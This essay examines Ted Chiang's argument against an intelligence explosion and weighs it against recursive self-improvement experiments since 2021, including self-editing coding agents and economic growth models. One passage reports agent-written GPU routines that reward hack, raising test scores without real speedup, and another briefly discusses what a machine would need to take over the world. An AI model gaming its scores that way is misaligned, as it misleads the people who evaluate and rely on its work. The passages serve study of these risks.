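# Ted Chiang's "Why Computers Won't Make Themselves Smarter" and the evidence since

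## What did Chiang argue, and against whom?

Ted Chiang is an American science fiction writer whose stories have won four Hugo, four Nebula and four Locus awards. His "Story of Your Life" (1998) became the film *Arrival*. He also writes essays on artificial intelligence for general readers and has become a prominent critic of technology companies' claims about it.

Ted Chiang's essay "Why Computers Won't Make Themselves Smarter" argues against the idea of an intelligence explosion, a runaway process in which machines design better machines, which design still better ones. *The New Yorker* published it in 2021, on 31 March according to *Until Its Time Comes*, De Vries's reply from the following month. Chiang was then artist in residence at the University of Notre Dame's Institute for Advanced Study. Olsen's notice on the university's website, *Ted Chiang Publishes Article in New Yorker, Appears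 on Ezra Klein Show*, quotes his thesis that an intelligence explosion becomes "less plausible" the more closely people scrutinise the assumptions behind it.

The mechanism behind the predicted runaway is called recursive self-improvement. An AI system improves itself, and the improved system carries out the next round of improvement. It matters little to the argument whether a machine rewrites its own program or builds a separate successor, as long as the newest version does the next round. LessWrong Wiki's *Intelligence explosion* describes the process as a feedback loop that runs until it meets some limit, which leaves open how far off that limit is.

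### Good's argument

The idea goes back to the statistician I. J. Good. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, held that human survival depends on building such a machine early, and expected ultraintelligent machines to design all the later ones. His case for an explosion takes up a single paragraph, which Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, quotes in full. With its unstated step written in, it runs as follows:

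1. An ultraintelligent machine far surpasses every human being, however clever, at every intellectual activity.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design a machine better than itself.
4. That machine could do the same, and so could its successors, with no ceiling low enough to stop the series early.

Good concluded that there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, and that human intelligence would fall far behind.

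Good never wrote down the claim that the series of improvements keeps going. Chalmers explains how Good's definition is supposed to yield one round. A machine that is better than people at designing machines can design a better one than the best that people can design. If people designed the first machine, it can therefore design one better than itself. Even this step may fail, because Good compared his machine with any single person, while a large team drawing on a long tradition would presumably build it. If the round does succeed, the definition still doesn't settle how hard it is to design the next machine, or the one after that.

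Chalmers gives an example of how the series could fizzle out. A 10% gain in intelligence produces a 5% gain in the next generation, then 2.5%, and so on. Compounded, these gains level off about 21% above the starting point, however many generations follow. Every machine designs a better one, as Good supposed, but there is no explosion. The philosopher Catherine Stinson makes the same point. She writes that the argument is an induction, or a slippery slope turned on its side, and that "the slope must remain slippery all the way down" (Stinson, in *Raising an AI Teenager*, a chapter for a book on Chiang's philosophy).

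*Measuring the intelligence of an idealized mechanical knowing agent* (2019) reaches a more radical result. It defines a formal measure of intelligence on which, under the paper's assumptions, no system working alone can design a more intelligent one. The argument relies on ordinals, numbers that extend counting past the finite. A decreasing sequence of ordinals always ends after finitely many steps, so a line of machines designing machines would have to end too. Few people would adopt such an idealised measure, and the paper leaves open the possibility that designers who collaborate could succeed. Still, one consistent measure on which the step fails is enough to show that it is not true by definition.

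Some who find the idea credible grant this. *The Singularity May Be Near* (2017) argues, much as Good did, that a system better than people in every domain would also be better at AI research, and would therefore improve its successor if improvement is possible. It concedes that the possibility of improvement "remains a speculation" and calls this probably the strongest objection on its list.

Later writers brought the idea to many more readers. Vernor Vinge, another science fiction writer, introduced the word "singularity" in 1983 and spread it with an essay ten years later. The philosopher Nick Bostrom wrote a book about the prospect, *Superintelligence* (2014). The physicist Max Tegmark discussed it in *Life 3.0*, and the computer scientist Stuart Russell defended a version in 2019. De Vries reports that Chiang quotes both Tegmark and Russell as proponents, but De Vries objects that neither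 expects a singularity to come about through recursive self-improvement. However, Thorstad, a philosopher who criticizes the whole idea in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, counts Russell among its defenders.

### The comparison with a proof of God

Chiang likens the case for an intelligence explosion to the ontological argument for the existence of God. Anselm of Canterbury gave the first version in Western Christian thought in 1078. He defined God as a being so great that nobody can conceive of a greater one. If such a being existed only in the mind, one could conceive of something greater, the same being existing in reality, which contradicts the definition. Anselm concluded that God exists in reality. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ontological Arguments* gives a shorter variant: God by definition has every perfection, existence is a perfection, so God exists.

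Immanuel Kant's famous objection to the ontological argument was that existence is not a real predicate, meaning that it can't be written into a definition as power or goodness can. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Bertrand Russell thought it much easier to feel sure that such arguments fail than to say exactly where. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Anselm* raises a more general worry, which is that finding out whether unicorns or viruses exist requires looking for them. Thinking about a concept can show that a few things, such as square circles, don't exist, but the ontological argument is unusual in trying to show that something does exist this way.

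The Mac Observer's *The Singularity*, a short notice of Chiang's essay, mentions his comparison of Good with Anselm but doesn't explain it. The likeness is fairly easy to reconstruct from Good's wording. Both men derive a claim about the world from a definition that contains a superlative. Anselm defines the greatest conceivable being and concludes that it exists, while Good defines a machine that beats everyone at everything and draws conclusions about what would happen once somebody built it.

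The charge mostly holds against Good's own paragraph. He gives no evidence there that each machine will be able to design the next one, yet he uses the word "unquestionably" for his conclusion. The parallel is looser than it looks, though, because Good did not try to prove from a definition that an ultraintelligent machine exists. He claimed only that certain things would follow if one did, and he had a separate theory, based on the workings of the brain, of how people might build it. Kant's objection therefore doesn't apply to him. The general worry still does, because people need evidence to know how quickly machine design gets harder.

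The charge does not hold against later authors who state the missing premise and argue for it. Chalmers's version, which he calls the proportionality thesis, is that increases in intelligence always bring proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems. He calls it the argument's most crucial assumption and lists ways it could fail: intelligence may have an upper limit, returns may diminish, or more intelligent systems may not be better designers. Stinson supports the last possibility with evidence about people, noting that information technology has one of the lowest correlations with general intelligence of any school major. This weakens arguments that infer design ability from general intelligence, but not Good's argument, because he defines his machine as better than people at design.

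Chalmers's argument also works without the word "intelligence". It applies to any capacity, such as programming ability, for which raising a system's level by some factor raises the level of the best system it can build by at least the same factor. If people can build a system δ times as capable as themselves, with δ greater than 1, that system can build one at least δ times as capable again, and after *n* generations the level is at least δⁿ times the human one. A steady gain of 10% per generation produces a hundredfold increase in 49 generations, whereas the halving gains described earlier never produce one. The dispute is over which of these cases the world resembles. Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk who also starts from Good's paragraph, calls the study of such returns "An Open Problem".

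Chalmers's evidence is thin. He observes that a small difference in design capacity between Alan Turing and an average person was enough for Turing to design a computer while the average person designed nothing important. Thorstad replies that this example covers only one moment, at the very start of computing, when the easy discoveries had not yet been made. He adds that many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than Turing but much worse at designing computers.

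Bostrom gives a more detailed argument, in which intelligence grows at a rate equal to optimisation power (the quality-weighted design effort going into the system) divided by recalcitrance (the effort each further gain requires). *Don't Fear the Reaper* (2017) restates his argument as numbered propositions and includes his claim that recalcitrance is probably lower for machines than for human minds because of the physical properties of computers. If optimisation power is proportional to the system's own intelligence, *I*, and recalcitrance is constant, the growth rate is proportional to *I* and intelligence grows exponentially. If recalcitrance instead falls as 1/*I*, the growth rate is proportional to *I*², and intelligence becomes infinite in a finite time. On Bostrom's figures, as Thorstad reports them, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, grows a thousandfold within 17.9 months and becomes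 infinite at 18 months.

Bostrom justifies falling recalcitrance by appealing to Moore's law, the long-running doubling of computer hardware capacity roughly every two years. He supposes that roughly constant effort sustained a doubling every 18 months. Thorstad answers with economists' estimates that the productivity of semiconductor research fell eighteen-fold between 1971 and 2014, so the doublings continued only because labour and capital grew enormously. He also doubts that hardware is a fair proxy for intelligence. Transistor counts on the best chips rose about 33 million times in fifty years, but hardly anyone would call today's computers 33 million times as intelligent. These are serious objections to the quality of Bostrom's evidence, but Anselm offered no such evidence, so the comparison with him no longer fits.

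### How strong the claim is

Chiang makes four points besides the comparison, and both Cowtrix, in *Why Computers Probably Will Make Themselves Smarter*, and de Vries answer them. First, programmers can use a compiler, the program that translates source code into instructions a processor can run, to compile its own source code, and this does not lead to runaway self-improvement. Second, nobody knows how far designers can optimise a system for every possible situation, including new ones. Third, there is no reason to think that a person with an IQ of 300 would know how to raise another such person's IQ to 350. Fourth, the recursive self-improvement that does occur takes place, Chiang writes, "at the level of human civilization as a whole".

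He needs these points because showing that the argument gives no good reason to believe in an explosion does not show that an explosion cannot happen, just as a faulty proof of God's existence does not make atheism true. The Mac Observer misses this difference when it takes the ontological comparison to mean that the singularity "probably won't happen". Chiang's title sounds categorical, but the subtitle, as recorded in Locus' *Blinks*, reads "We fear and yearn for 'the singularity.' But it will probably never come." Titles are a poor guide to his views in any case, since he doesn't always choose them. He told Crockett (2025), in *Life Is More Than an Engineering Problem*, that he had not picked the title of a later essay on AI and art, and suggested a milder one.

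Some readers overlooked the "probably". In *Story of Your Strife* (2021), a thread on the discussion site MetaFilter, one commenter objected that declaring a technology impossible tends to look stupid within a couple of decades. Another pointed out that Chiang never argues that artificial life is unattainable.

A gap in Good's logic isn't enough to show even that an intelligence explosion will "probably never" happen. For that, Chiang needs either his four further points or a presumption that explosions are unlikely. Thorstad defends the presumption. He argues that it is an extraordinary claim that machine intelligence will keep growing at an accelerating rate until it exceeds human intelligence by several orders of magnitude, and that the claim deserves little credence without extraordinary evidence. He says explicitly that this doesn't make an explosion physically impossible. Strong evidence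 for an explosion would weaken the presumption, which counts most against the most dramatic scenarios. *What remains of the singularity hypothesis?* considers the philosophers' criticisms and judges the most extreme scenarios highly improbable, but finds it credible that recursive self-improvement could quickly change language models' abilities enough to matter for safety. That view is consistent with all of Chiang's objections to Good.

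### What Chiang has said since

Around the time the essay came out, Ezra Klein asked Chiang on his podcast whether people should fear superintelligent AI. According to Olsen, Chiang answered that most fears about technology are best understood as fears about "how capitalism will use technology against us". His later statements on AI are more about this concern than about Good's argument.

Chiang came closest to the technical question in his January 2025 interview with Crockett for the *Los Angeles Review of Books*. He cited papers suggesting that language models (programs that learn from huge amounts of text to predict the next word) get diminishing returns from more data and processing power. He said that such models do not become capable of "actual reasoning", and that the problem seems fundamental to their architecture. If he was right, language models would never become Good's ultraintelligent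 machine, so the question of what such a machine does next would not apply to them. But those papers dated from the previous couple of years, and much stronger models have since replaced the ones they studied. He also doubted that "the alignment problem", the problem of making AI systems act on human values, is anything new. He observed that large corporations behave worse than most of their employees, and that solving a maths problem would not fix that. Self-improvement does not come up in the interview.

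Chiang's June 2026 essay in *The Atlantic* was about consciousness. In *Ted Chiang argues an LLM chatbot is as conscious as Microsoft Word*, Toohey (2026) reports his argument that a chatbot's persona is a fictional character, like Julius Caesar in a dialogue that a model writes on request. Toohey's brief summary does not mention self-improvement, and the argument has little bearing on it. Chalmers stipulates that, for the explosion argument, intelligence is a matter of behaviour alone, so a machine with no inner life could still design a better machine.

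Four months later Chiang spoke to the novelist Charlie Jane Anders about how to write fiction about thinking machines without adding to the industry's publicity. In Anders's *A.I. Stories in the Age of AI Hype*, he agrees with a description of AI as a political project that moves power towards centralised structures, and finds it "very hard to see how AI helps labor against capital". He is concerned there with who gains from existing machines, and does not connect this to Good's prediction.

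## Does a compiler that compiles itself show that self-improvement stops?

Chiang's compiler example is the easiest of his points to check, because compilers that compile themselves are common. A compiler has its own source code, which it can translate into machine code, the instructions a processor runs. Programmers call this bootstrapping.

A full bootstrap of GCC, a widely used free compiler, builds the compiler three times, according to the manual page *Makefile Targets*. The computer's existing compiler does the first build, and the compiler produced by each build does the next. In theory, the second and third builds give the same result, and a standard command checks whether they do.

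Suppose a team writes a new compiler that produces much faster machine code than their old one, and the old compiler takes 100 seconds to translate the new one's source code.

| Build | Compiler that does the work | Time (invented) | What comes out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The old compiler | 100 seconds | The new compiler, in slow machine code |
| 2 | The output of build 1 | 100 seconds | The new compiler, in fast machine code |
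| 3 | The output of build 2 | 40 seconds | An exact copy of the output of build 2 |
| 4 | The output of build 3 | 40 seconds | Another exact copy |

Build 1 produces a compiler that contains all the new methods for producing fast code but runs slowly, because the old compiler generated its machine code. In build 2, this compiler applies those methods to its own source code, and the resulting compiler runs two and a half times as fast. Further builds produce no change.

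A compiler's output depends on the rules in its source code and on the program it translates. The compiler's own speed affects only how long the translation takes. If *S* is the source code and *C*₁, *C*₂ and *C*₃ are the outputs of the first three builds, then *C*₂ = *C*₁(*S*) and *C*₃ = *C*₂(*S*). Since *C*₁ and *C*₂ follow the same rules, they turn *S* into the same machine code, so *C*₃ = *C*₂. The process has reached a fixed point, a state that it reproduces unchanged. If GCC's last two builds differ, there is probably a bug.

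The example supports part of Chiang's case. A program can improve itself a great deal in one round and gain nothing from the next, so a system that can improve itself can't necessarily keep doing so. But the proof depends on *S* staying the same. When a programmer edits GCC's source code, the rebuild carries the change through all three stages, and the new compiler may well be better than the last. The proof therefore doesn't cover a system that writes new source code for itself and tests the result. Such a system might still stall because it runs out of changes that help, but only experiments can show whether it does.

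### A compiler written by AI agents

AI systems can now write the source code of a compiler. Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, reported in February 2026 that sixteen agents had written a compiler for the programming language C in about two weeks. An agent is an AI model that carries out a task over many steps, using tools such as a code editor. The agents ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, cost just under $20,000 and produced about 100,000 lines of code. Their compiler could build the core of the Linux operating system for three families of processor, as well as the database SQLite and the game *Doom*.

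The compiler still needed GCC to compile a small piece of code that starts Linux on ordinary PCs. Even with every optimisation switched on, it produced slower programs than GCC does with optimisation off. Carlini thought the project had nearly reached the limits of the model, because new features and bug fixes kept breaking things that already worked.

The agents wrote new source code, which a bootstrap doesn't do, but this was not self-improvement. Self-improvement requires the new code to change the system that wrote it, and nothing the agents wrote made Claude any better at writing compilers. Their compiler can't even compile itself, since it compiles C and is written in Rust.

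### Systems that rewrite their own code

AlphaEvolve, an agent from Google DeepMind, comes closer to self-improvement than a compiler that compiles itself. Google's Gemini language models propose changes to a program, automatic evaluators run and score each version, and the more promising versions become the starting points for further changes. *AlphaEvolve* (2025), Google DeepMind's announcement of the system, reports that it sped up one matrix-multiplication routine in Gemini's training by 23%, which shortened the training by 1%. A system that runs on Gemini had therefore made the next Gemini slightly faster to train. The announcement doesn't give the price of running the system, but Google DeepMind estimates that it replaced weeks of expert work with days of automated experiments.

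The two percentages imply that the routine took up only about 5% of training time, so even an infinitely fast version would have saved no more than that. AlphaEvolve sped up training but did not change Gemini's weights, the numbers set in training that determine how a model behaves.

Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026), an update a year later, describes the system as a regular tool in the design of Google's next AI chips. In two days, the system also found better rules for managing fast memory, a job that had previously taken people months. But each of these gains has its own limit, and neither announcement shows that earlier gains sped up later ones.

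The Darwin Gödel Machine edits itself more directly. It is named after the Gödel machine, a theoretical design by the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber that would rewrite its own code only after proving that the change was beneficial. Such proofs are impossible in practice, so *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu et al., 2025) replaces them with tests. The system starts with a simple coding agent that has two tools, one for running commands and one for editing files. In each round it picks an agent from an archive, favouring high scorers with few descendants. A separate model reads the logs of that agent's failures and suggests an improvement. The agent then writes the improvement into its own code, and the new version takes a coding test. Any version that can still edit code joins the archive, even if it scores worse than its parent.

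After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50% of the test problems from SWE-bench, a collection of real software faults, up from 20%. On Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages, a separate run raised the score from 14.2% to 30.7%. The SWE-bench run took about two weeks and cost about $22,000.

All these gains came from changes to the scaffold, which is the code, tools and stored notes that turn a model into an agent. The model itself didn't change. For example, the agents learned to replace single passages instead of whole files, and to make several attempts at a problem and choose the best. The improvements also carried over to a newer model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved 19% of the problems with the original scaffold and 59.5% with the evolved one.

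Zhang and colleagues tested whether better agents also make better improvers by running a version in which the original agent wrote every change. This version improved at first, but its gains soon tapered off, while the full system kept improving. This is evidence of some real recursion, although the full system cost more than twice as much to run, which may explain part of its advantage. The full system ended about level with the best open-source agent designed by people, which scored 51% on the same problems. It is unknown whether a longer run would have improved it further.

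Later work has made the process faster. *Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents* (Ren, Rong and colleagues, 2026) describes ELITE, a system that never tests its candidates on coding problems while it evolves. It writes several different changes to the same parent agent, discards versions that fail basic checks such as whether the code compiles, and combines compatible changes from the rest into one successor. On 60 problems from another benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, its score rose from 60.0% to 85.6%. On the same problems, the Darwin Gödel Machine reached 86.7% but took 8.8 times as long as ELITE, and a related system, the Huxley-Gödel Machine, reached 88.3% but took 3.2 times as long. The three scores are within two problems of one another, possibly because the unchanged language model prevents any scaffold from raising the score much further.

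A different experiment, AIDE², bears most directly on Good's argument. Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents*, had one agent rewrite the scaffold of another for eight days. Each rewritten agent worked on the same AI research tasks with the same budget, and the researchers' program kept a rewrite only if it did better on data that the rewritten agent could not see. The program kept seven of the 99 rewrites, which raised the score from 0.703 to 0.778. The company's own research agent, which people had developed over two years, scored 0.749. In two repeat runs, the program kept two and four rewrites.

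Among other things, the rewrites made the agent divide its effort between several approaches and replaced an ever-growing history of past attempts with a short summary. The agent also improved on four benchmarks that had played no part in choosing the rewrites:

| Benchmark (higher is better) | Original agent | Agent from step 47 | Agent from step 85 | Human-designed agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
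| ALE-Bench, programming contests | 1536 | 1713 | 1790 | 1511 |
| MLE-Bench, machine-learning contests | 0.678 | 0.730 | 0.722 | 0.708 |
| FML-Bench, machine-learning research | 15.0% | 19.7% | 19.9% | 19.6% |
| WeatherBench 2, weather forecasting | 0.262 | 0.798 | 0.793 | 0.404 |

On all but the first of these, the agent had made nearly all its progress by step 47.

Despite the paper's title, the human-designed agent wrote every rewrite in this run, and the improved agents wrote none. Srikanth and colleagues added an "ignition test" in which the agent from step 47 took over as the editor. They ran 50 steps three times with each editor. The average final grade was 0.780 with the improved agent and 0.782 with the human-designed one. Runs edited by the improved agent seemed to reach their final level sooner, but results varied so much between runs that the researchers call this inconclusive,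 and further runs would have cost too much. The agent had become better at research tasks, but there is no good evidence that it had become better at improving agents. The comparison was harder than the Darwin Gödel Machine's, in which the other editor was the simple agent that system had started from.

All of these systems left the model's weights unchanged. In *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*, Fan, He and colleagues (2026) let an open model with 27 billion weights edit its own weights. The model could see its marked answers to practice maths problems and run itself a limited number of times. The researchers blocked all the usual training methods, so it had to work out by reasoning which weights to change. It submitted an edit in three of eight sessions and withdrew its edit in the other five. The best edit, made in a session of a few hours on a single graphics processor,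 raised accuracy on 490 new problems from 57.2% to 63.8%.

That edit raised one internal setting by the same amount throughout much of the network, and fewer answers then ran out of space before reaching a conclusion. In one example, the original model had repeated the same sentence 549 times without answering. The edit probably helped the model finish problems it could already solve, rather than teaching it new mathematics. Smaller models did much worse, and one with 9 billion weights cut its own accuracy from 47.5% to zero. Every session started from the original weights, so no edited model edited itself further. Like build 2 of the compiler, the experiment was a single round of improvement, and it doesn't show whether another round would add anything.

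Training is the more usual way to change weights, and AI agents can work on that too. *A-Evolve-Training* (2026) describes a loop that edits the code and data for the later stages of training a 30-billion-weight model. Each trial is a complete run of those stages, so a failed attempt uses far more compute than a failed change to a scaffold.

### Can a system improve at tasks nobody has specified?

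A better compiler is easy to define, but Chiang's second point was about general intelligence, which must also cope with situations that nobody has listed in advance. Cowtrix replies that if generality has a limit, there is no reason to expect it near the human level, and the limit might be far higher. Cowtrix also argues that generality in modern AI is a statistical property, so trainers can measure it from outside and train for it without understanding how it arises, and the system itself does not have to aim at it.

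The evidence since 2021 mostly supports the second reply, because it shows that a designer doesn't have to specify every task. Developers train language models on very broad data, and a single model can then do many kinds of work. The model in the weight-editing experiment solves maths problems and also finds the right place to click on 93 out of 100 screenshots. When Fan and colleagues gave it a damaged copy of itself, it found a repair using only written maths problems, and that repair restored 83% of the original accuracy on six sets of image tasks. The gains of self-improving agents also carry over to other tasks. AIDE² made some of its largest gains in weather forecasting, which was not among the tasks that guided the rewrites, and a version of the Darwin Gödel Machine that evolved mainly on Python exercises also improved in other programming languages.

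However, a computer could score all of these tasks. Maths problems have reference answers, weather forecasts can be compared with the recorded weather, and software comes with tests. Google DeepMind restricts AlphaEvolve to problems with solutions that a computer can check automatically. In a similar method, described in *ThetaEvolve* (2025), people must first design an "unhackable evaluator" by hand. ELITE evolves without task scores, but its performance collapsed when Ren and colleagues removed the basic checks, and they still needed a benchmark to find out whether the final agent was better.

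An agent's score can rise without the agent getting better at its task. About a quarter of the rewrites that AIDE² graded and rejected had beaten the current agent on the scores that agents could see, but were no better on hidden data. Srikanth and colleagues also asked their agents to speed up routines for graphics processors, then tested the routines in real training programs. They counted a routine as reward hacking, meaning a gain in the score without a matching gain in what the score is supposed to measure, if it crashed there or lost more than half of its speed advantage. This happened in 55% of cases for the original agent, 32% for the final one and 39% for the human-designed one. The improvement is encouraging because nobody had selected for it, but even the final agent failed in about a third of cases when real use differed from the test.

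A narrower version of Chiang's point remains. Self-improving systems have improved at tasks that nobody specified, but so far only where their performance could be scored. This probably limits AI research less than most fields, because it has many usable measures, such as training speed and accuracy on unseen problems. It matters more for decisions such as which research question to pursue, where it may take years to tell whether a choice was good.

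## Do the limits on human self-improvement apply to machines?

Nobody has found a way to make a very intelligent person much more intelligent, and Chiang suspects machines would face the same difficulty. In his example, a person with an IQ of 300 would have to work out how to raise another person's IQ from 300 to 350.

Cowtrix answers that Chiang chose an unfairly large step, since a rise from 300 to 301 is easier to imagine and fifty such rises add up to the same improvement. This argument works if the steps stay about equally hard. If each point took twice as much work as the one before, the fiftieth would take more than 500 trillion times as much work as the first. Dividing a large improvement into small ones doesn't show how quickly the work grows, which is the gap Chalmers found in Good's argument.

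Machines have a clear advantage over people here because they are easier to experiment on. Programmers routinely copy a program, change one part of the copy, test it and discard it if it does worse. The self-editing agents did the same, and most of their changes failed. A designer who can test changes this easily doesn't need to understand intelligence well enough to predict which ones will help. Nobody can experiment on a living brain this way, so the human record of self-improvement is weak evidence about machines.

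Chiang anticipates part of this reply. Some people argue that a system's intelligence can rise without anyone fully understanding how the system works, and he objects that they assume there are hidden "intelligence knobs" that a clever enough designer could find. Cowtrix answers that AI has a known knob, computing power. A person can't attach a second brain to the first, but simpler AI methods that use more computing power have repeatedly outperformed those based on researchers' own ideas about how to build intelligence.

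Evidence since then has supported cowtrix on this point. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, report that developers have multiplied the computing power used in training by four or five every year since 2010. They also report that, on average, a tenfold increase in computing power goes with a gain of about 15 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. For comparison, Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Claude Opus 4.7.

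So more computing power can make AI more capable, but each further gain takes ten times as much as the last. Software also can't add computing power by itself, since that requires chips, power stations and buildings. Most recent work on the intelligence explosion is therefore about what AI could achieve by improving software on existing hardware.

### A hundred years in a room

Chiang also doubts that speed would be enough. He imagines a program as capable as an average human programmer, running for a year on a computer a hundred times as fast. He compares this to locking an average person in a room for a hundred years with nothing to do except a programming task.

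In Chiang's novella "The Lifecycle of Software Objects", which Stinson discusses, a woman who raises digital beings reflects that common sense comes from twenty years of living in the world, and that such experience is "algorithmically incompressible". A faster processor wouldn't speed up the world around the program.

But only one program has to gain the experience, because its developer can then copy it. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) estimates how many copies a single company could run. OpenAI's computers can generate about 10 trillion tokens (fragments of words) a day. On a set of AI research tasks, models used about 500,000 tokens in runs of up to eight hours, roughly a researcher's working day. Dividing 10 trillion by 500,000 gives the equivalent of 20 million researchers, and Chan and colleagues allow for a tenfold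 error in either direction.

Their estimate assumes that a model as good as an expert researcher would cost no more to run than today's models. It also leaves out the quality of the research. Chan and colleagues concede that even an enormous number of mediocre researchers might not replace one genius, and copies of a single model may share the same blind spots. Still, millions of fast copies that can read one another's results are very different from one person working alone.

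### Improvement across a civilisation

Chiang's strongest argument is probably that progress depends on a whole civilisation. Scientists build on the work of other scientists, so even a machine as clever as the cleverest person would lack most of what makes progress possible. According to de Vries, Chiang uses the Manhattan Project, the wartime programme that built the atomic bomb, as an example of how many people a great technical advance can require.

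De Vries mostly agrees, but objects that nobody in AI research is trying to build a program that improves itself in isolation. Search engines respond constantly to their users, neural networks draw their data from many sources, and researchers and AI systems look for improvements together. These examples from 2021 are rather weak, because search engines don't do research. The objection is stronger now that language models learn from a large part of what people have written and agents can use other people's software. But De Vries also concedes a good deal to Chiang by describing people and machines improving AI together, whereas Good expected machines to take over the work.

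No established writer on AI risk appears to have published a direct reply to the essay. Scott Alexander (*Maybe The Real Superintelligent AI Is Extremely Smart Computers*, Slate Star Codex) and Olle Häggström (*Two excellent contemporary writers*, 2018) replied to an earlier essay in which Chiang compared superintelligent AI with capitalism.

By then, the civilisation argument had already received a long answer. François Chollet, who created Keras, a widely used library for building neural networks, had made the argument in 2017. He argued that a gifted person born 10,000 years ago, without writing or much knowledge to learn from, could not have achieved what a similar person can today. He also argued that people with exceptionally high IQs don't take over the world or solve its major problems. He expected billions of people, with their books, mathematics and computers, to eventually produce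 a superhuman AI, but he thought this AI would be no more able than any single person to build something greater than itself. He added that civilisation's own self-improvement has produced only linear progress, because every gain runs into some new bottleneck.

That December, Yudkowsky replied in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion*, published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which he co-founded. He argues that we can infer little about the range of possible minds from the range of human ability. All people have brains of much the same size and design, he says, so even John von Neumann, one of the most gifted mathematicians of the twentieth century, differed only slightly from everyone else in the respects that matter. It would likewise be a mistake to infer from the cleverest chimpanzee's inability to build rockets that no human could reach the Moon.

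His main example is AlphaGo Zero, a program from DeepMind that learned the board game Go in 2017. It used none of the knowledge of Go that people had accumulated over many generations. It played against itself for three days and became far better than any human player. This refutes the general claim that no single system can outdo what a civilisation has built up. It is less convincing about research, because Go has exact rules and every game ends with a clear result, so the program could produce all the experience it needed. An AI researcher, by contrast, has to run experiments to find out whether an idea works.

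Yudkowsky also mentions a chess game in which world champion Garry Kasparov beat thousands of people who chose their moves together online. He concludes that human minds combine inefficiently, partly because speech is slow. Each generation of people also has to learn everything afresh, while a program can copy what another program has learned. One game is weak evidence that minds combine inefficiently, but the point about copying is sound.

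He agrees with Chollet that science has recently advanced at a steady rate, which he blames on bureaucracy. But over longer periods the world economy has grown exponentially. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) describes a 1993 study by the economist Michael Kremer, who found that over the last million years the rate of economic growth had risen roughly in proportion to population. More people had more ideas, and better technology then supported more people.

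Chiang may well be right that civilisations improve themselves and individuals don't. But given Kremer's finding, a civilisation's progress depends on how many minds are at work, and a company can add AI systems much faster than human populations grow. Chiang's argument is therefore also a reason to think AI could speed up progress.

### When progress speeds up and when it slows down

More minds don't guarantee faster progress, because the remaining problems may get harder. The computer scientist Ed Felten made this case in January 2018 on the blog of Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, using the example of chess programs. For more than thirty years, their hardware and algorithms both improved exponentially, but their Elo ratings, the standard measure of chess skill, rose only linearly.

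Felten finds it very plausible that designing machines is like this. Suppose a machine's rate of progress is proportional to the logarithm of its intelligence. A machine a million times as intelligent as the first would improve only twice as fast as one a thousand times as intelligent, and there would be no explosion. He puts the burden of proof on those who predict one.

But the chess example depends heavily on how one measures skill. A lead of 100 Elo points gives a player an expected score of 64%, or odds of about 1.8 to 1. A lead of 400 points gives odds of 10 to 1, and 800 points gives 100 to 1. So when a player's Elo rating rises linearly, the odds of beating a fixed opponent rise exponentially. For an intelligence explosion, the measure that matters is how much faster research goes.

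Stinson also doubts the chain of improvements, but because social and practical skills would have to improve along with programming skill. A machine that wanted to take over the world would need mines, ports, power grids and people's cooperation. This is a good objection to stories in which a machine that is brilliant at programming quickly becomes all-powerful. It is a weaker objection to the idea that software progress could speed up, because most of that work happens on computers.

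*Why AI may not foom*, an old post on the discussion site LessWrong ("foom" is slang for a sudden explosion), notes that software twice as good at improving itself does the same work in half the time. Progress therefore stays steady if each doubling takes twice as much work as the last, speeds up if it takes less, and slows down if it takes more. The post also points out that an AI equal to all the world's AI researchers would at first make progress only as fast as they do.

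Economists use an equation for research, which Charles Jones introduced in 1995, that makes this precise:

g = c·E^λ·A^(−β)

Here *A* is the level of the software, for example how much work it gets out of a given amount of computing power, and *g* is the growth rate of *A*. *E* is research effort and *c* is a constant. The exponent λ describes how progress changes when more researchers work at once. If λ is less than 1, doubling the number of researchers less than doubles progress, because they duplicate some of one another's work. The exponent β describes how quickly new improvements become harder to find.

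If a fixed number of people do the research, *E* stays the same and growth slows down as *A* rises. Now suppose that AI does all the research on a fixed stock of hardware. Software that is twice as efficient lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers, so *E* rises in proportion to *A*. Putting this into the equation, and letting *c* absorb the constant of proportion, gives:

g = c·A^(λ−β)

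Growth speeds up if *r* = λ/β is greater than 1. This ratio, called the returns to research effort, is the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. Each doubling of *A* takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the one before. That factor is 0.71 if λ is 1 and β is 0.5, and 1.41 if λ is 0.5 and β is 1. The table assumes that the first doubling takes a year.

| Doubling of software efficiency | λ = 1, β = 0.5 (*r* = 2) | λ = 0.5, β = 1 (*r* = 0.5) |
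|---|---|---|
| First | 12 months | 12 months |
| Second | 8.5 months | 17 months |
| Third | 6 months | 2 years |
| Fifth | 3 months | 4 years |
| Tenth | About 16 days | About 23 years |
| First ten together | 3.3 years | 75 years |

Ten doublings make the software about a thousand times as efficient. A compiler reaches a fixed point because its source code never changes, but the software in both columns never stops improving itself. Only the left-hand column looks like an explosion. Under its formula, infinitely many doublings take less than three and a half years. Ord doubts that anyone in the field takes such infinities literally. Progress would run into some limit first, though possibly after an enormous improvement.

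### What the estimates show

In a 2025 article for Epoch AI, a research institute that studies trends in AI, Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill estimated *r* from the history of three areas of AI research. Chan and colleagues report that Ho and Whitfill's central estimates range from 1.2 to 1.9, all in the explosive range. The estimates are very uncertain, and in two of the three areas the plausible values extend well below 1.

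Chan and colleagues average the estimates to get λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, which means each doubling takes 76% as long as the last. If the doubling time starts at 4.5 months, progress would be ten times as fast as today within about a year and a half.

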